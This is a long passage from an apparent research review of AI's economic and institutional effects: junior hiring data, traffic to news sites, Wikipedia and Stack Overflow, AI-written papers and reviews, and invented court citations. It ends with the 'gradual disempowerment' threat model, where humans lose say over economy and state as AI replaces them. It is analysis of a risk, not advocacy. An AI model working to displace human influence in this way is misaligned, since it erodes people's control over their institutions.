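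Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in exposed jobs in 2022, so a 19 percent shortfall among young workers in those jobs comes to at most about 1 percent of all jobs. But nobody stays in this age band for more than four years, so the number employed in it responds to hiring almost as quickly as a direct count of new hires would. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which tracks the figures, presents such groups as a possible leading indicator for the wider economy.

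The estimate rose from 13 percent to 16 and then 19, partly because the method changed. The two earlier figures adjusted for events that affected a whole firm, and the latest one does not. On the current measure, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they prefer the current measure because it requires no modeling choices. They also report that the firm-adjusted estimates were sensitive to how they prepared the data, which is a reason to trust the earlier figures less.

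The figure probably doesn't hold for the whole country either. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. In ADP's data, growth in young workers' jobs from 2022 to 2024 was 13 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In a large government survey, the difference was only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. For professional, information and financial firms, the gap is similar in both sources, at more than 20 points. The sources differ mainly on education, health and public administration, and a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of that difference.

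### Studies that find little or nothing

The strongest evidence against AI as the cause comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering eleven exposed occupations such as accounting, journalism and software development. They matched the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent.

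They also found the American pattern, a decline in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI. But the decline was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect firms that had adopted it to hire fewer of them than other firms did.

This result does not rule out that AI reduced hiring. About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer neither encouraged their use nor provided them, so the comparison group included many AI users. A marketing agency that avoids AI may also lose clients to one that uses it, and stop hiring as a result. Comparing the two agencies would then show no effect, even though AI had reduced hiring at one of them. The Danish data also end in December 2024, while much of the concern is about what newer systems can do. Still, anyone who blames AI has to explain why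 hiring at firms that adopted it looks so similar to hiring at other firms.

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks the whole American workforce, report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's update of October 14, 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These findings are good evidence against mass displacement, but they don't settle much about beginners, because a shortfall of about 1 percent of jobs would hardly change the national mix of occupations.

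Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its own measure, "observed exposure," in March 2026. It counts a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. Fully automated use counts in full, and assistance counts half. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude's observed use covered 33 percent. Programmers scored highest of any occupation, at 75 percent, and 30 percent of workers scored zero.

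The choice of cutoff matters as much as the choice of score. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, calculates in *AI versus the China Shock* that about 27 percent of American workers are exposed if the cutoff is that AI could speed up at least half of their tasks in this way. If the cutoff is 90 percent of tasks, fewer than 1 percent are exposed. Both figures use the scores by Eloundou and colleagues, which reflect what language models could do in early 2023 and probably understate what they can do now.

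Anthropic's researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, and estimated that they could have detected a rise of about one percentage point. The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14 percent since 2022, though this barely reached statistical significance. There was no such fall among workers over 25. Anthropic sells AI and has usage data only for its own model. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, so its researchers' mild findings do not simply repeat what the company has said publicly.

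Unlike Blinder's scores, Anthropic's are weakly correlated with the government's job projections. For each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected job growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower.

### The figures from autumn 2026

If employers had stopped hiring graduates on a large scale, unemployment among recent graduates should have risen in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates' unemployment rate in June, July and August with the rate in the same months of the previous four years. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

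California has begun matching unemployment claims to occupations' AI exposure scores. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) report in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* that there has been no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations. But claims from college-educated workers in those occupations rose after 2022, and rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area. That suggests some layoffs, which the payroll study did not find. In the September update, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations had fallen by 4 or 9 percent, depending on the exposure measure.

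The hiring gap was still widening in June, but data published up to October showed no matching rise in unemployment. Both can be true because unemployment data can miss beginners who aren't hired. Someone who has never held a job generally can't claim unemployment benefits, so counts of claims leave them out, just as the old layoff survey missed people whom employers never hired. A graduate who works in a café because no bank would hire her counts as employed. The autumn figures are reassuring about joblessness among the young, but they can't show whether the exposed occupations are training enough people to replace their current workers.

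### Interest rates, the pandemic and other suspects

ChatGPT appeared eight months after the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates, while technology firms were still cutting back after a hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several possible causes other than AI by adjusting for how strongly each should affect an occupation. The table compares job growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth.

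| Adjustment | Gap in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
| All three | −8, not statistically significant |

Interest rates do not explain the gap well. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept growing after rates stabilized and began to fall. However, the sensitivity scores are based on rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected goods-producing industries, so they may not capture how high borrowing costs affect software companies.

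The pandemic boom explains only part of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed ones, rose by about 13 percentage points from 2018–2019 to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterward. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises an objection about timing, and the early part of the decline does predate the chatbot. A firm that hired too many beginners in 2021 might also hire unusually few for several years. But all of those beginners have now left the 22-to-25 age band, so this explanation gets weaker the longer the gap lasts.

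A tax change is another possible explanation. From 2022, American firms could no longer deduct research costs, including software development, in the year they paid them. If this were the main cause, leaving out technology firms and computer occupations should have removed most of the gap, but it made little difference. The gap also kept widening after Congress restored the deduction for domestic research in July 2025. An American tax rule can't explain the decline in Denmark either.

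A general hiring slowdown is harder to rule out as the cause. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which reviews this research, describes the argument that when firms hire few people, the youngest group shrinks because its members grow older and few new hires replace them, while older groups gain the people who age into them. The effect should be stronger in AI-exposed jobs, because more of them require a degree and their workers start later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

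Remote work and education remain plausible alternative explanations for the decline in entry-level work. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method with payroll data and still found an AI effect. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was more available. Adjusting for education halves the gap, but it is unclear whether the adjustment is appropriate. It removes a false signal if pandemic schooling left graduates less prepared, but part of the real effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

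AI probably accounts for some of the gap, since none of the other explanations readily predicts that it would be largest where people use AI to automate tasks. No one knows how much, and the lower estimates deserve as much weight as the 19 percent estimate.

Better data could narrow the range. ADP's records don't identify firms, so researchers can't check which of them use AI. Government employment records cover nearly everyone and include age and industry, but usually not occupation. A monthly version that added occupation and each employer's use of AI would let researchers repeat the Danish comparison on an American scale. Rules requiring firms to report AI-related job changes could supply some of this data. Researchers would still lack an equivalent of Craigslist's staggered arrival, because ChatGPT became available across the country on the same day and firms choose when to adopt it.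 A large employer that introduced AI tools in randomly chosen offices and published its hiring in each office would provide a cleaner test than any of these studies.

A recovery in general hiring would help show how much of the gap for beginners in AI-exposed jobs is due to AI. Berger (2026) reports in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)* that American labor data looked stronger in late October than two or three months earlier, though not as good as in September. If general hiring recovers and the gap narrows, the slowdown was probably a large part of the cause. If the gap keeps widening through a recovery, the case that AI is a cause becomes much stronger.

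### What young mathematicians expect

Early-career mathematicians' expectations of staying in academia changed before any hiring figures could. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three researchers at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so their views may have changed again since.

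The 70 percent is a share of people, and does not tell us how far anyone's chances fell. It would be the same if each of them had gone from a 30 percent chance to 29 percent or from 30 percent to none. With 268 answers, random error is only about 5 or 6 points either way, but worried people may have been keener to respond. If they were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share p satisfies

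2p / (2p + (1 − p)) = 0.70,

which gives p ≈ 0.54. A majority would still be pessimistic, though a much smaller one.

The survey also can't show that universities will hire fewer mathematicians. Hiring depends heavily on budgets and student numbers, and an AI system that proves theorems doesn't directly change either. The respondents may be right, but so far they have only made a forecast. They are the people with the most at stake, and most of them have never sat on a hiring committee.

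Such forecasts can still affect what happens. If talented students give up on doctorates, the supply of mathematicians will shrink before any department has cut a post, much as computer science lost students during the offshoring scare. To distinguish a fall in demand from a fall in supply, researchers could count both advertised posts and applications to doctoral programs. Surveying the same 268 people again in two years, and recording who had left and why, would show how accurate their pessimistic forecasts were.

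### How far the China shock is a guide

Factory employment also shrank during the China shock largely because factories hired fewer young workers, so a drop in junior hiring reminds economists of it. David Autor, who helped measure that shock, stresses a difference in remarks excerpted by MIT. Chinese competition was bad for American firms, he says, because they could no longer charge their old prices. AI may raise firms' productivity, which makes it attractive to business but potentially more disruptive to labor. The politics also differ, because furniture makers and their workers both wanted protection from imports, while an employer that saves money with AI has little reason to side with the graduates it didn't hire.

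EIG argues that the comparison with Chinese import competition should make people worry less about AI. Most of the 5 percent of workers whom Chinese imports hit hardest, about 6 million people, had no more than a high-school education. Workers exposed to AI are better educated and better paid, and similar workers coped well with Chinese imports. In exposed manufacturing industries, the lowest-paid workers lost the equivalent of 1.2 years' earnings over sixteen years, while the highest-paid third lost essentially nothing. AI exposure is also spread evenly across the country. The ten local labor markets most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. Local economies can absorb scattered losses more easily, and if losses are large everywhere, lower interest rates can help, whereas they couldn't help when losses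 were concentrated in a few furniture towns.

EIG concedes that AI could move faster than Chinese imports did or displace far more people, but thinks both unlikely because data centers take years to build. Its argument that exposure to AI is similar across regions is persuasive, but actual losses look less even. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21 percent in the West and 7 percent in the South. Some of that may reflect the technology industry's troubles.

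The argument about education has a bigger gap, because the people who came through the China shock unharmed were experienced high earners, while those now missing from exposed occupations are beginners with degrees but no experience. Students who graduate into a recession may be a better comparison. In a 2012 study, Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated into a recession earned less for about ten years. The loss is serious but usually temporary, because employers eventually start hiring again.

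EIG is probably right that AI will not ruin many towns the way furniture towns were ruined. But researchers who look only at broad groups of workers can miss losses that fall on one age group within particular occupations, just as easily as they missed the losses in those towns.

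## Courts, scientific journals and reference sites: early measurements of strain from AI

Payroll records can show whether firms still hire beginners, but many institutions also depend on work that these records don't capture. Volunteers write Wikipedia, scientists review each other's papers for free, and judges rely on lawyers to cite cases that exist. Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI undermines all such arrangements, and call it "a death sentence for civic institutions". Their essay contains few measurements, but the institutions keep records of visits, questions, submissions and filings, and some of these go back well before ChatGPT.

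### How AI could weaken an institution

Hartzog and Silbey, who teach law at Boston University, use "institution" to mean the shared norms and roles that set out how people in a field should behave. They count the law as an institution, but a court as an organization. An institution lasts as long as people inside and outside it believe in it and experienced members pass on what they know.

On one view, AI weakens institutions in three ways, one of which is by eroding expertise. When a system seems good enough, managers are tempted to replace the people who would have trained their successors, and those who remain get out of practice. The institution is also harmed when the system is wrong, because somebody has to find and repair the mistake.

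AI takes over decisions that people ought to be able to question. A taxpayer might learn that she owes $100,000 from an agency that can't explain how its software reached the figure. Institutions also need members who will sometimes refuse to follow procedure. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was a computer error and did not pass it on.

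The last route is isolation. People learn to cooperate and disagree by dealing with colleagues, and AI removes many of those interactions. The essay cites a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes extra work for whoever receives it. About half of the recipients thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability, and 42 percent found the sender less trustworthy.

None of this requires anyone to misuse AI, as Hendrix (2026) points out in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* when introducing an interview with the two professors. The essay is therefore a fairly pure example of a warning about delayed structural harm.

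Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published the best reply to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he asks what AI is supposed to be worse than. Hartzog and Silbey describe courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to work, but real ones often don't work that way. Someone who can't afford a lawyer is choosing between imperfect help from AI and no help at all.

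Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, notes that Perlman's school has embraced AI and that Perlman had Claude help draft the reply. Neither fact makes the question less worthwhile. Horwitz thinks the two sides also disagree about how to decide. Perlman wants to compare costs and benefits for each use of AI, while Hartzog and Silbey use language suited to a harm catastrophic and irreversible enough to justify precaution. Horwitz adds that people were losing respect for institutional roles well before AI arrived, and compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire.

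Perlman's question is the right one to ask about the data, because a series that was already falling in 2019 needs a different explanation from one that began falling in 2023. Some steps in the original argument are also weak. Its claim that AI rarely produces truly original ideas fits badly with the new mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. More seriously, the essay gives no date or rate, and it names no observation that would count against it. The abstract still contained the "death sentence" after a revision in June 2026.

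Loss of trust and solidarity is hard to measure, but two narrower mechanisms leave good records. First, readers stop visiting the sources that AI answers draw on. Second, AI makes it easy to produce a paper or a legal filing, while checking one takes as long as before.

### Fewer visits to the sources behind AI answers

AI answers may draw on Wikipedia for a question about a medieval king, or on a local newspaper for one about a school closure. A reader who is satisfied with the answer doesn't visit the source, and so never sees its ads, donation appeals or edit button. If enough readers stop visiting, the source may shrink, and AI systems will have less to draw on. But fewer visits do not always lead to fewer contributions or lower quality.

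In July 2025, the Pew Research Center published a study of how often people click on links when Google shows an AI summary. It tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March of that year, including nearly 69,000 Google searches. About 18 percent of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result after 8 percent of searches with a summary and 15 percent of searches without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1 percent of the time. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative.

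The comparison is not an experiment. Google tended to show summaries for long searches phrased as questions, and a search that one sentence can answer may have led to fewer clicks anyway. If the summaries did cause the whole difference, the number of clicks per 100 searches in that month was

0.18 × 8 + 0.82 × 15 ≈ 13.7,

compared with 15 if there had been no summaries. That is a fall of about 8 percent. With a summary on every search, the fall would be 47 percent. The damage to websites therefore depends heavily on how often Google shows summaries, which Google knows and outsiders have to estimate.

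News sites have lost far more than 8 percent of their visits. *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026), published by the trade publication Press Gazette, gives combined monthly visits to the 50 biggest news sites in the United States. The total was 4.0 billion in July 2023, 4.9 billion in July 2024 and 3.1 billion in July 2026, a fall of 37 percent in two years but only a little over a fifth in three. July 2024 was an exceptional month for news because Joe Biden left the presidential race and a gunman shot at Donald Trump. Google had also given AI summaries to all its American users in May 2024, which makes it hard to separate the causes of the decline.

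Visits from search engines fell by 42 percent between 2024 and 2026, but search's share of all visits only fell from 32 to 30 percent. Visits from other sources must therefore have fallen sharply too, so the drop in search visits is not strong evidence that AI summaries caused the decline.

| Monthly visits, 50 biggest US news sites | July 2024 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From search | 1.57 billion | 0.93 billion | −0.64 billion |
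| From everywhere else | 3.33 billion | 2.17 billion | −1.16 billion |

Nearly two-thirds of the lost visits had not come through a search engine, so summaries on search pages can't directly explain them. Some readers have moved to social media or to individual writers. Visits to Substack, which hosts newsletters, almost tripled in three years. Others may now ask a chatbot about the news, and few of them click through to news sites. Only 0.4 percent of visits to the average site came from generative AI. The true decline is probably somewhat larger than these totals, because Tobitt started from the biggest sites in 2026, which leaves out any that had collapsed by then.

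What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025) cites Medill's 2025 report, which found that traffic to the 100 largest newspapers fell by more than 45 percent in four years. The 2026 report's 50 percent fall in traffic to local papers' websites also took four years, according to a Japanese trade article, 久遠 (2026), *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合*. The two figures may cover different groups of papers, so they are poor evidence that traffic is falling faster.

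Much of the fall also came too early for AI to have caused it. The 2025 figure is a comparison with 2021, when the pandemic was still driving people to news sites. Pew found that the 50 largest dailies had about 20 percent fewer monthly visitors in the last quarter of 2022 than a year earlier, and ChatGPT wasn't released until November 30, 2022.

Small publishers seem to be worse off than large ones. Local News Industry Pulse, citing Axios, reports that their search traffic fell by 60 percent in two years, based on data from the analytics company Chartbeat. Large publishers held up better because more of their readers come directly or through email. Reaching readers this way is an adaptation that works best for publications they already know by name.

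Owners can also adapt in ways that do little for readers. Keierleber (2026) reports in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* that executives at McClatchy, a 169-year-old newspaper chain, told employees in November 2026 that local journalism was no longer a viable business model. As at Schibsted, the company may find a way to survive that leaves little room for reporting.

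### Wikipedia's readers and Stack Overflow's questions

Wikipedia's losses are much smaller. In October 2025, Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views in recent months were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024. Around May 2025, the Foundation had noticed unusually high traffic that appeared to come from people, mostly in Brazil, and found that much of it came from bots built to avoid detection. The decline became visible only after the Foundation improved its filters and recounted. Anyone who uses web traffic as an early warning will face this problem increasingly often, since AI companies' software visits the same pages.

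Those bots also cost the Foundation money. It reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth use for image and video downloads had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, mostly because automated programs were collecting material for AI. Wikipedia was therefore serving more data while fewer people read it. Miller warned that fewer visits could eventually mean fewer volunteers and donors.

There is little sign so far that people have stopped editing Wikipedia. In a 2024 study, Neal Reeves and colleagues compared editions in languages whose speakers mostly had access to ChatGPT with editions in languages whose speakers mostly did not. They found slower growth in readership where ChatGPT was available but hardly any effect on editing. In 2025, Liang Lyu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write about the subjects of existing articles in the English edition. Among popular, newly created articles, those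 that resembled ChatGPT's answers had lost more views and edits than the rest. Total editing can therefore stay steady while people read and edit less about the subjects that AI covers best.

Wikipedia's English edition also lost more than a third of its active editors between 2007 and 2013, and *MIT Technology Review* ran an article called "The Decline of Wikipedia". Researchers attributed much of the decline to strict rules and automated tools that drove newcomers away. The number of editors then stopped falling, and the encyclopedia kept growing. Wikipedia survived a loss of editors that was proportionally several times larger than its current loss of readers, but in 2013 it didn't also have to compete with AI models trained on its articles.

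Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, is the clearest case of collapse. Its users posted around 200,000 questions a month at the peak in 2014, a little over 100,000 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. Almost half of the fall came before ChatGPT. By then the site held answers to most common questions, and its moderators were notorious for closing new ones as duplicates.

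In a 2024 study, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues isolated part of AI's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early version of ChatGPT was not much use. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was 25 percent lower than expected from the comparison sites. Questions from experienced users fell about as much as those from beginners, and the average quality of posts did not change, so the decline was not limited to the easiest questions.

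This damages the site as a public forum, and the damage is probably hard to reverse, because experts won't stay to answer questions that rarely come. It is less clear that programmers are worse off. Most of them presumably get answers faster than before, and without being criticized for asking. The old answers, which cover over 20 million questions, are still online.

Programmers have lost the forum's flow of new public answers. When a programmer solves a problem with a chatbot, only the programmer and the company that runs the chatbot can read the exchange. AI systems can learn about a new programming tool from its manual and source code, so they may be able to answer questions about it without the forum. One could test this by comparing how well they answer questions about tools released before 2022 and tools released after 2024. If the answers about newer tools are clearly worse, even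 after allowing for how widely people use them, then the loss of the forum has started to hurt its former users.

### When submissions are cheap and checking is not

A journal that can review 100 papers a month can keep up with 95 submissions. If AI helps authors write faster and submissions rise to 115, the backlog grows by 15 a month. After a year, 180 papers are waiting, and a new one waits an extra 1.8 months for review to begin. Reviewers still spend as long on each paper, so readers notice nothing. During that year, waiting time is a leading indicator of strain, which would show up in published quality only later.

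The wait starts to grow even before submissions exceed capacity, because papers arrive irregularly. In the simplest model of a queue, where papers arrive at random and one reviewer handles them one at a time, the average time from arrival to decision, in months, is

1 / (capacity − submissions).

The delay is three days with 90 submissions a month, six days with 95, and a month with 99. Real reviews take much longer, but the pattern is similar. An editor who saw the delay grow tenfold while the journal was still nominally keeping up would have good reason to recruit reviewers.

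Suppose the editor instead asks reviewers to spend 13 percent less time on each paper. Capacity rises to 115 papers a month and the backlog stops growing. But if 30 of those papers have serious flaws, and hurried reviewers catch half of them instead of 60 percent, the journal publishes 15 flawed papers a month, up from 12. Waiting time levels off just as quality begins to fall, so someone who tracked only the backlog would conclude that the problem was over.

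AI can also speed up the checking. If software that verifies references and statistics raised capacity to 120 papers a month with no loss of care, the journal could handle all 115 new papers and five from the backlog. Clearing the backlog of 180 would still take three years.

Editors can measure the quality of reviewing directly. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to several hundred reviewers. Those who replied found two on average. This low score is a useful baseline for Perlman's question because it dates from long before AI. A journal could repeat the test every year and learn more about its own condition than it would from any count of AI-written text.

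### AI-written papers and AI-written reviews

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched 15 million biomedical abstracts for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became popular after ChatGPT's release. They compared each word's frequency in 2024 with the frequency predicted from earlier years, and concluded that AI had helped with at least 13.5 percent of that year's abstracts. Weixin Liang and colleagues put the share in computer science at up to 22 percent by September 2024. The method only works while AI-assisted text contains recognizable words, so later estimates may be lower just because authors have learned to delete them.

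These figures measure a change in how scientists write, which has benefits, particularly for the many who have to publish in a foreign language. The effect on volume is more worrying for editors. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that researchers posted more preprints (papers made public before review) after they began using AI. The increase was about a third on the main server for physics and computer science and more than half on the servers for biology and social science. Some of these researchers may have started using AI because they had several papers to finish, which would exaggerate the effect.

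The same study found that papers in complex, polished prose tended to be better before AI, but that the relationship was reversed among manuscripts written with AI. Editors may therefore be losing a quick way to judge how careful the work is, and those who relied on good writing as a sign now have to read the methods section.

Reviewers also use AI. Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI had written or heavily altered between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text of reviews at several AI conferences, with a higher share in reviews submitted close to the deadline. They found no sign of this at the *Nature* journals. For the 2026 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, Pangram Labs classed 21 percent of nearly 76,000 reviews as fully AI-generated. Pangram sells software for detecting AI text, so it profits from high numbers. Its estimate also counts whole reviews, while the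 earlier one measures a share of text, but letting AI write an entire review goes further than having it fix the grammar.

ICLR received about 19,500 papers that year, up from about 11,600 the year before. Part of this growth comes from the boom in AI research, and submissions had been rising quickly before ChatGPT. Because a conference announces its decisions on a fixed date, it has to handle the extra papers with more reviewers, less experienced reviewers or less work per review, rather than a longer wait. The AI-written reviews look a lot like reviewers doing less work per review.

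AI-assisted peer reviews may not all be worse than the reviews they replaced. At ICLR 2025, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts, for instance by pointing out vague criticisms. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27 percent revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. The reviewers in that trial still had to read the paper. Hartzog and Silbey's argument fits AI that replaces reviewers' judgment, but it doesn't fit AI that prompts reviewers to reconsider their judgment as well, though both can count as "AI in peer review".

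GPTZero, another detection company, searched the 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and reported about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 of them, or 1 percent. An invented reference means that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up, though it doesn't make the paper's results wrong. Authors garbled references long before ChatGPT, so running the same search on papers from 2019 would help show whether the rate has risen.

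In October 2025 the main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting survey articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them, because AI had made them so easy to produce. On Wikipedia, Creston Brooks and colleagues used AI-text detectors set to flag only 1 percent of older articles, and these flagged about 5 percent of the English articles created in August 2024. A year later the site's editors agreed that administrators could delete obviously unchecked AI articles without the usual week of discussion. Both rules reduce reviewers' work by skipping some checks, and both will turn away a few good contributions.

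### Invented cases and people without lawyers

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up, and a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since collected cases worldwide in which a court found that someone had relied on material made up by AI. His list had passed 700 cases by the end of 2025. He told reporters that year that new cases had gone from a couple a week to a couple a day.

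The growth is real, but part of it comes from better detection, because judges and opposing lawyers now look for invented citations and people send Charlotin examples. US federal courts alone receive some 300,000 civil cases a year, so the known failures are still a tiny share. The list includes only errors that someone caught, so a fall in the number could mean that newer AI systems invent fewer cases or that courts have stopped looking. To tell which, a court would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings, say 500 a year, and publish the error rate.

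The count also lags, because a case enters the list only after a judge has written about it. It does show that courts are adapting. They have fined lawyers, and many judges now require anyone who used AI to disclose it or confirm that they verified the citations. But the people who check filings use AI too. In October 2025, two federal judges admitted that members of their staff had used AI to draft rulings that the judges issued with serious errors and later withdrew.

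Many of the invented citations come from people who represent themselves, and AI can help these people while adding to the courts' work. Federal court statistics provide a baseline. From 2000 to 2019, plaintiffs without lawyers brought about 11 percent of civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. A clear rise above that level would be a leading indicator of strain, because filings increase before delays do. It could also mean that more people are winning valid claims. Suppose 100 people used to file on their own and 10 of them won. If 150 now file and 15 win, AI has helped five more people get something they were owed. If 150 file and still only 10 win, the court has 50 percent more of these cases and nobody has gained. Filing counts can't distinguish these outcomes, so courts would need to publish case results too. Cuts to legal aid or a bad economy could also increase filings.

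Evidence from outside the courts gives Perlman some support. Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped write about 18 percent of the text in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes them on to banks and lenders. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that complaints that seemed to be AI-written were more likely to get the customer some relief. This doesn't prove that AI made the difference, because people who think of using it may also be better at complaining. But if clear writing was the reason, part of the advantage will disappear once everyone's complaint is equally well written.

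### Damage, change and too little data

The table sorts the data series by how strong a conclusion each can support. "Damage" here means damage to the institution, which may or may not be a loss to the public.

| Series | Leads or lags | Main rival explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to news sites | Leads advertising and subscription income | 2024 election, pandemic, social media | Damage, with AI's share unknown |
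| Wikipedia page views | Leads donations and editing, if those fall at all | Social video, changes in bot detection | Change |
| Questions on Stack Overflow | Led at first, now lags | Strict moderation, common questions already answered | Damage, partly from AI |
| AI text in papers | Leads the volume of submissions | Detection errors | Change |
| AI-written peer reviews | Leads published quality | Growth of the field, detection errors | Early sign of damage at AI conferences |
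| Invented citations in court | Lags | More checking | Too short |
| Cases filed without a lawyer | Leads delays in court | Legal aid, the economy | Can't separate harm from benefit without outcomes |

The two series with the clearest damage come from sites that were already losing visitors or questions before ChatGPT, which fits Horwitz's view that AI speeds up an existing decline better than the idea that it dooms these sites. Wikipedia, which depends on neither advertising nor a steady supply of questions, has lost little so far. This comparison covers only three kinds of website and provides no evidence about courts, which can't go out of business and may get slower and less careful for a long time without anyone being able to tell what year the decline began.

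The table omits waiting times, although the queue example suggests they would be among the most useful warnings. Many journals print the dates on which they received and accepted each paper, often going back decades. Researchers could compile those dates by field and check whether delays have grown faster where authors use AI most. Editors would have to supply data on rejected papers, but the dates for published papers are free to collect.

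## Measuring how much say humans keep in decisions

A court's delays and error rates could both fall while its judges did little more than sign rulings that software had written. Someone tracking only those two figures would not see that the judges had stopped deciding cases. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, with no sudden takeover. Several researchers have tried to measure this loss of influence, each in quite different ways.

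### Why it matters that institutions need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the hypothesis in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper for a machine-learning conference. People influence large institutions by voting or taking their money elsewhere, but also by being necessary to them. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Companies need workers and customers. Culture has depended on people too, so beliefs that left their followers unable to work or raise children have tended to die out. If AI can do the work, a government can tax the companies that run the AI, and much of the pressure to meet people's needs disappears without anyone voting to remove it.

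A loss of human say in one area can then cause losses in others. Companies that need few workers have more money for lobbying and fewer employees who might object. People who get their news and entertainment from AI may come to see handing decisions to it as normal. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it, so the combined loss would be a delayed structural harm on the largest scale.

The argument depends most on the claim that states treat people well because they need them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's coauthors, defended this claim in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He argued that democracy spread through competition, because schooling ordinary people and giving them a say in government made a country richer and stronger in war. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Liberal democracy emerged around the time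 of the Industrial Revolution, which fits his argument, but many other things changed then too.

Democracies also spend heavily on retired people, whose labor they no longer need, partly because retired people vote. Duvenaud could answer that workers won the vote while states needed them, and that no democracy has yet existed in a country where hardly anyone works. The closest cases are countries that depend on oil revenue. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can outlast the need that helped create them.

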